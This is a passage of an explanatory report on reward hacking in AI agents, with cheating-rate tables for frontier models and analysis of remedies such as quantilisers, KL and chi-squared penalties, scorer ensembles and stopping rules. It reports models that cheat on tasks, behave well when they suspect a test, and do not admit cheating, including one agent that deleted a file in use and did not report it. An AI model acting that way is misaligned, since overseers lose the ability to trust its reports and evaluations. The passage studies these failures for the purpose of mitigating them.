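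None of these versions of o3 had received safety training, so the figures don't apply to the model OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognise this kind of setup as a test and choose the answer they think will look good. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect.

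If a model does seek reward, including an ethics score in its training leads it to behave well wherever it believes that ethics counts towards the score, and to make the same mistakes as the grader. Such a model resembles the agent in Turner's argument, which aims at the rating rather than what the rating is supposed to measure. Further training against bad behaviour may not help much, because the model can respond by updating its beliefs about what earns reward.

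### Lower cheating rates in the newest models

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published test results that look encouraging by comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks, as a share of each model's runs averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

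| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

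Results from five months earlier had seemed worse. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on computer security tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A Chinese report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

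These numbers suggest that cheating has declined, but they don't measure the decline. The British tests used different tasks and a different definition of cheating, and Gray Swan's table compares developers at one point in time. A proper comparison would run the older models on the newer test.

If the newest models do cheat less, the hopeful explanation is that developers have learned to train cheating out of them. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports on a promising change to training that discourages it. Clearer instructions also seem to prevent some cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated in 88 percent of the relevant runs. After the researchers added one sentence stating which should take priority, no model cheated in 280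 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them. Since one sentence was enough to stop the cheating, it probably resulted from wrong guesses about what counted as success.

The less hopeful reading is that the newest models have become better at recognising what graders penalise. A reward-seeker would score well on a test for cheating whenever it suspected that cheating counted against it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, but a model could still suspect that it is being tested. On this reading, cheating rates would stay low wherever the work looks as if someone will check it, but might be higher elsewhere.

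Another explanation may be that a more capable model can finish more of its tasks honestly and so has less to gain from cheating. In the example with a penalty of 20, if the reward for honest work rises from 4 to 9, a violation has the higher expected reward only when the chance of detection is below 5 percent, instead of 30 percent. Cheating could therefore become less common without any change in the model's tendency to follow rules, and it could return when the tasks get harder.

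The large differences between models released at about the same time support the hopeful reading insofar as they show that training with rewards doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. They don't show whether the best models are honest or merely careful. Developers could investigate this by running the test with invented documents on the released models. If a model kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader, its low cheating rate would be much better evidence of honesty. Developers could also give the model tasks with no honest solution, where it would start to cheat again if it had stopped only because it had no temptation to cheat.

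## Limiting how hard the score is maximised

A designer who cannot remove every error from a score can still limit how hard the agent maximises it. An agent that settles for a good option, or stays close to behaviour that people already trust, has fewer chances to find those errors, but it also passes up some options that really are better.

### Sampling from the top fraction

The best-known rule of this kind is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's example of the problem, an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash.

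A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution D, such as how often people take each action in a given situation. It ranks the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of D. With q at 0.01, it picks at random from the highest-scoring 1 percent of what people do, and with q at 1 it imitates them.

No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D:

P(a) ≤ D(a) / q

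The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of D. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of. No other rule that keeps every action within the same limit has a higher expected score.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the actions people take causes a disaster. If q is 0.01, the agent's chance of causing a disaster is at most 1 in 1,000 per choice, and it reaches that limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1 percent. An agent using argmax would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score. The table also shows the average true value of the chosen action, using the earlier example in which value and error each have a standard deviation of 1.

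| q | Average true value, disaster aside | Greatest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 1 in 100 |

Moving from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average value by about a quarter and makes the possible harm ten times larger.

The guarantee is useful only for harms much rarer than q. Suppose people ask for the key 60 percent of the time, wait 30 percent, steal it openly 9 percent and "borrow the key while the owner sleeps" 1 percent. At w = 10 the last option, a disguised theft, has the highest score, so with q at 0.01 the agent steals the key every time. With q at 0.1 it steals the key one time in ten and otherwise asks.

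Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. After three separate choices with q at 0.01, a sequence of actions can be a million times as likely as it is under D. If the harms of the three actions add up, the total is still at most 100 times the total under D. But this limit doesn't hold for harm that comes from combining the actions, as when copying a letter, taking a key and opening a door are each harmless alone. Applying the rule to whole sequences would restore the limit, but good sequences are much harder to find.

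A designer can get a similar guarantee from best-of-n sampling, which makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is under D. Picking the best of 100 draws from D has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Training a model to be a quantiliser is harder, and a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilisation as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

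*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

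The quantilisers did better than agents trained to maximise the score, which exploited the flaw in all three tasks. But plain imitation of the human players did somewhat better than the quantilisers in the car and pinball tasks. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping robot task, with q at 0.01. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 percent contains only about four of the 380 recorded pinball games, compared with 38 recordings in the robot task.

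Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on the direction of the scorer's errors. It holds if there is a limit to how far the score can underrate an action. Without that limit, a quantiliser may do worse in the worst case than either imitation or full maximisation.

### A robot that chooses among 75 plans

Another way to soften the choice is to replace argmax with a Boltzmann policy, which only favours higher scores. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried this on a simulated robot arm that ranks its plans by a composite score. A trained policy proposes up to 75 short plans, a second simulator predicts what each would do, and the robot scores them by

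0.5 × safety + 0.5 × task progress

The researchers added errors to the second simulator, such as misplaced objects or an arm that responded too strongly. The safety score counts predicted violations, such as touching a person's hand, so it isn't a learned estimate of ethics. But the robot chooses the same way as an agent with an ethics scorer.

Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of plans from one to 75 cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With a perfect simulator, the share fell to 4.5 percent. In some groups of tasks, however, more search increased violations. In one group of hard tasks involving people, violations rose from 10 to 18 percent as the number of plans grew from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out that group because it shows the effect clearly.

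With the Boltzmann policy, the share of runs that finished the task safely rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent for one kind of error, from 47.8 to 52.2 percent for a second and from 44.5 to 45.8 percent for a third. The best strength differed for each kind of error, and the researchers found it by trying several on the same tasks. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so chance could explain part of the gains.

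### Staying close to a reference policy

The KL penalty keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how strong such a penalty needs to be. They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r over the situations and actions that this policy produces. They define reward hacking as maximising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

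They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. One computes it by dividing the agent's probability of each action by the reference policy's, averaging this ratio over the agent's own behaviour, and subtracting 1.

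If an agent drops half of what the reference policy does and does the rest twice as often, the ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 0.8, the true reward rises by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so χ² is 99. If the scores are normally distributed, its proxy gain is about 2.7, and r would have to be above 0.96 for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

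An agent that maximises the right-hand side of the inequality can't do worse than the reference policy, because keeping that policy would make the right-hand side zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better. The designer also has to know r, and if the reference policy steals, doing at least as well as it is a low standard.

The form of the penalty also matters. The model in the earlier example, which gave an absurdly high-scoring answer once in a thousand tries instead of once in a hundred million, had a KL of only about 0.01 but a χ² of about 100, so a penalty on χ² would be much harder to evade. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that the agent and the reference policy reach, not only their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's choices, but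 its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in four tests, where higher is better. Each penalised agent used the penalty strength that worked best for it.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
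| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The χ² penalty prevented such failures in every test. But the researchers needed the true reward to find the best penalty strength, and a designer who could measure the true reward would have little need for a proxy.

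### Stopping before the reversal

Karwowski and colleagues, whose geometry explained why a proxy can help at first and then do harm, used it to derive a stopping rule. The designer estimates the largest angle θ that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops as soon as

proxy gain / change in behaviour < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

In the example with chores and thefts, the angle is about 85 degrees and the right-hand side is 3.73. While the agent is filling idle turns, the left-hand side is 3.74, so training continues. When the agent starts to replace chores with thefts, the left-hand side drops to 0.71 and training stops. The agent ends with 4 chores and 8 thefts, worth 4 to the designer, instead of 12 thefts, worth −12.

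Twelve chores would have been worth 36, so the rule prevents the reversal but doesn't produce the best outcome. It also depends on a sound estimate of the angle θ. A designer who was confident that θ was at most 10 degrees would have set the limit at 0.65, and the agent would have replaced every chore with a theft.

In the small simulated environments described earlier, the rule prevented every reversal. It also lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a reversal is essential.

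### Several scorers instead of one

A designer can train several ethics scorers and use their average estimate or the most pessimistic one. Suppose three scorers rate the disguised theft at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and all rate asking at 0.1. At w = 10, asking scores 4. With the first scorer alone, the theft scores 6, so the agent steals. The theft scores 3 with the average estimate and 1 with the most pessimistic, so the agent asks in both cases.

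If the scorers learned from the same innocent sentences about borrowing, they might return 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. Even the most pessimistic estimate then leaves the theft with a score of 5.5, so the agent steals. Using the most pessimistic estimate also adds false alarms. If each of five scorers wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless commands, and their mistakes are independent, 41 percent of harmless commands are flagged by at least one scorer.

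Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove why averaging scorers helps when a model's training includes a KL penalty. If the scorers' errors are independent and average to zero, the trained model's true reward approaches what training on the true reward would achieve. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of scorers, so halving it takes four times as many scorers. If the scorers share an error, the model approaches what training on the shared error would produce, however many scorers there are.

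The KL penalty still matters when there are many scorers. For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound can multiply the scorers' error by up to about 7 when the penalty strength λ is 1, and by up to about 110,000 when λ is 0.2. With a weak penalty, the theorem therefore guarantees very little unless the averaged error is tiny.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite experiments with several scorers but ran none themselves. Coste and colleagues found that using several scorers reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that scorers built from the same original model tend to make the same mistakes, a pattern they call herding. Ethics scorers are likely to share mistakes too, because so many learn from the same few sets of crowdworkers' labels. Neth adds that even a set of proxies can miss a value that nobody can measure.

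*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism with a different signal. It lowers the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical answers, since a scorer is less reliable there. An ethics scorer with this correction might catch an unusual phrase like "borrow the key while the owner sleeps", but would probably miss the more ordinary "borrow the key".

### Setting a limit on harm

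Constrained optimisation sets a limit on the agent's average estimated harm instead of choosing a fixed weight for harm in the score. The usual method, which Safe RLHF applies to language models, takes the task reward, subtracts λ times the difference between the estimated harm and the limit, and adjusts λ during training. Since λ times the limit is the same for every action, the agent still maximises the composite score, task reward minus a weighted estimate of harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same equivalence for a limit on KL divergence.

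In the key example, stealing has a task value of 8 and a wrongness of 0.7, while asking has a task value of 5 and a wrongness of 0.1. If the designer limits average wrongness to 0.3, the best policy steals a third of the time and asks otherwise. Its average wrongness is 0.3 and its average task value is 6. The weight λ settles at 5, where stealing and asking have equal scores. If the limit is 0.05, the agent asks 37.5 percent of the time and otherwise waits, and λ settles at 62.5.

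Unlike a fixed weight, λ adjusts to the scale of the game's points. If the makers multiply all points by ten, λ also becomes ten times larger and the agent behaves as before. But a limit on the average permits occasional thefts, and it applies only to the scorer's estimate of harm. If the agent can use the disguised wording, which the scorer rates at 0.2, it can steal every time and stay below the limit of 0.3. λ then falls to zero because the estimated harm is below the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

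A stricter version applies the limit to every choice. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that discards any plan with a predicted violation and then picks the one with the most task progress. This stops the robot from accepting a predicted violation in exchange for progress, but not from choosing a plan whose danger the simulator fails to predict. When they applied the rule to the same saved decisions, the number of unsafe plans it chose rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, and no filter that relies on the same predictions could have caught these plans.

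### Aiming for enough

An aspiration-based agent aims for a target score instead of the highest possible one. In Heitzig and colleagues' designs, the user sets a target for the expected total, and the agent updates how much it still needs after each step. If the target is 5 and the first step earns 2, the agent then aims for 3 more.

The shopping simulation described earlier gives some support for limiting how hard the score is maximised, but only where the agent's estimates were very poor. With moderate errors, choosing a plan that scored below the top one would have lost value.

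A target score doesn't settle which plan the agent should choose. With 12 turns, each chore worth 4 on the proxy and each theft worth 5, an agent that aims for 48 could do 12 chores, 7 chores and 4 thefts, or 2 chores and 8 thefts. These plans are worth 36, 17 and −2 to the designer. All three are better than the −12 that full maximisation produces, but the agent needs another rule to choose among them. If that rule is to pick the plan with the lowest estimated wrongness, the agent is again searching for the ethics scorer's mistakes.

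### Changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the agent goes along. At each stage, the proxy would include the features that currently matter most and least to people relative to the resources each requires, while the other features stay fixed. They prove that this leads to the best state if their compactness condition holds. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

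Neth prefers a more modest approach called "chill optimization". The designer starts with the best proxy available, watches whether things are improving overall, stops the agent when they get worse, and looks for a better proxy. In the example with happiness and beauty, an agent that starts at (3, 3) would stop when the budget runs out. True utility would then be 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

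This method requires much less measurement, but Neth points out that the damage may appear late or have another cause. The agent also has to let people switch it off. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but only after releasing it to users, which illustrates both the method and its weakness.

Stopping at the first sign of decline can also be a mistake. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four patterns that true reward can follow as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a designer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later rise.

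### Armstrong's case for maximising

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that maximising can be the right response to uncertainty about values. He imagines a robot that can stand on a left or a right square, with an empty square between them. There is a 50.1 percent chance that people value each turn it spends on the left and a 49.9 percent chance that they value each turn on the right instead, and the robot can't find out which. It should go left and stay there. Over 100 turns, that is worth 50.1 on average, compared with about 49.5 if it crosses to the right halfway through.

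This looks like a disaster for the second possibility, but anyone who cared only about the right-hand square would have approved the policy beforehand, without knowing which square would turn out to be more probable. Armstrong concludes that people fear this kind of maximisation because of other things they know about their values. The fear is largely unwarranted if four conditions hold:

- The agent maximises an average of the candidate values, weighted by probability, and not just the most likely one.
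- The true values are among the candidates, and the agent doesn't give them a lower probability for being complicated.
- The candidates are on a common scale, so that the agent doesn't favour whichever is easiest to increase.
- If more of a good thing matters less and less, the candidates reflect that.

The last condition changes the robot's behaviour. If the value of a square grows with the square root of the turns spent there, staying on the left is worth 5.0 on average and dividing the time is worth 7.0. The robot then divides its time and serves both possible values, even with no limit on how hard it maximises.

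Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet. An agent could average several ethics scorers, much as expected choiceworthiness averages moral theories. But if all the scorers learned from labels on short sentences, perhaps none of them represents what people would think of the whole situation, and averaging them wouldn't add one that does.

The researcher Rohin Shah commented on Armstrong's post that the argument assumes the agent can never learn more about people's values. If it can, treating the current average as a fixed goal is almost always worse. For example, if the robot could spend one turn asking which square people value, it would earn about 99 instead of 50.1. Armstrong agreed that an agent that can learn shouldn't act as if it can't.

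### Which remedies have met an ethics scorer

Researchers have tested limits on harm more directly than the other remedies. Safe RLHF trains language models with a learned estimate of harm, and Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty reduced violations in a MACHIAVELLI game. In MoralityGym, however, the Lagrangian agent usually did worse than random play, even with accurate reports of harm.

The closest test of KL penalties is still the one by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which could not detect the safety scorer's own errors. The tests of quantilisers, early stopping and χ² penalties described above used games, simulations and general preferences between answers, not ethics scorers.

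GALAD, the agent whose proposals Delphi helped to filter, comes closest to testing a quantiliser that uses a learned estimate of ethics. It chooses among 40 commands drawn from a model of human play. If the draws are independent, GALAD is at most 40 times as likely as that model to choose any given command. The published comparisons varied the scorer and the penalties but not the number of draws, so they don't show how much of GALAD's good conduct came from limiting its choice to 40 commands.
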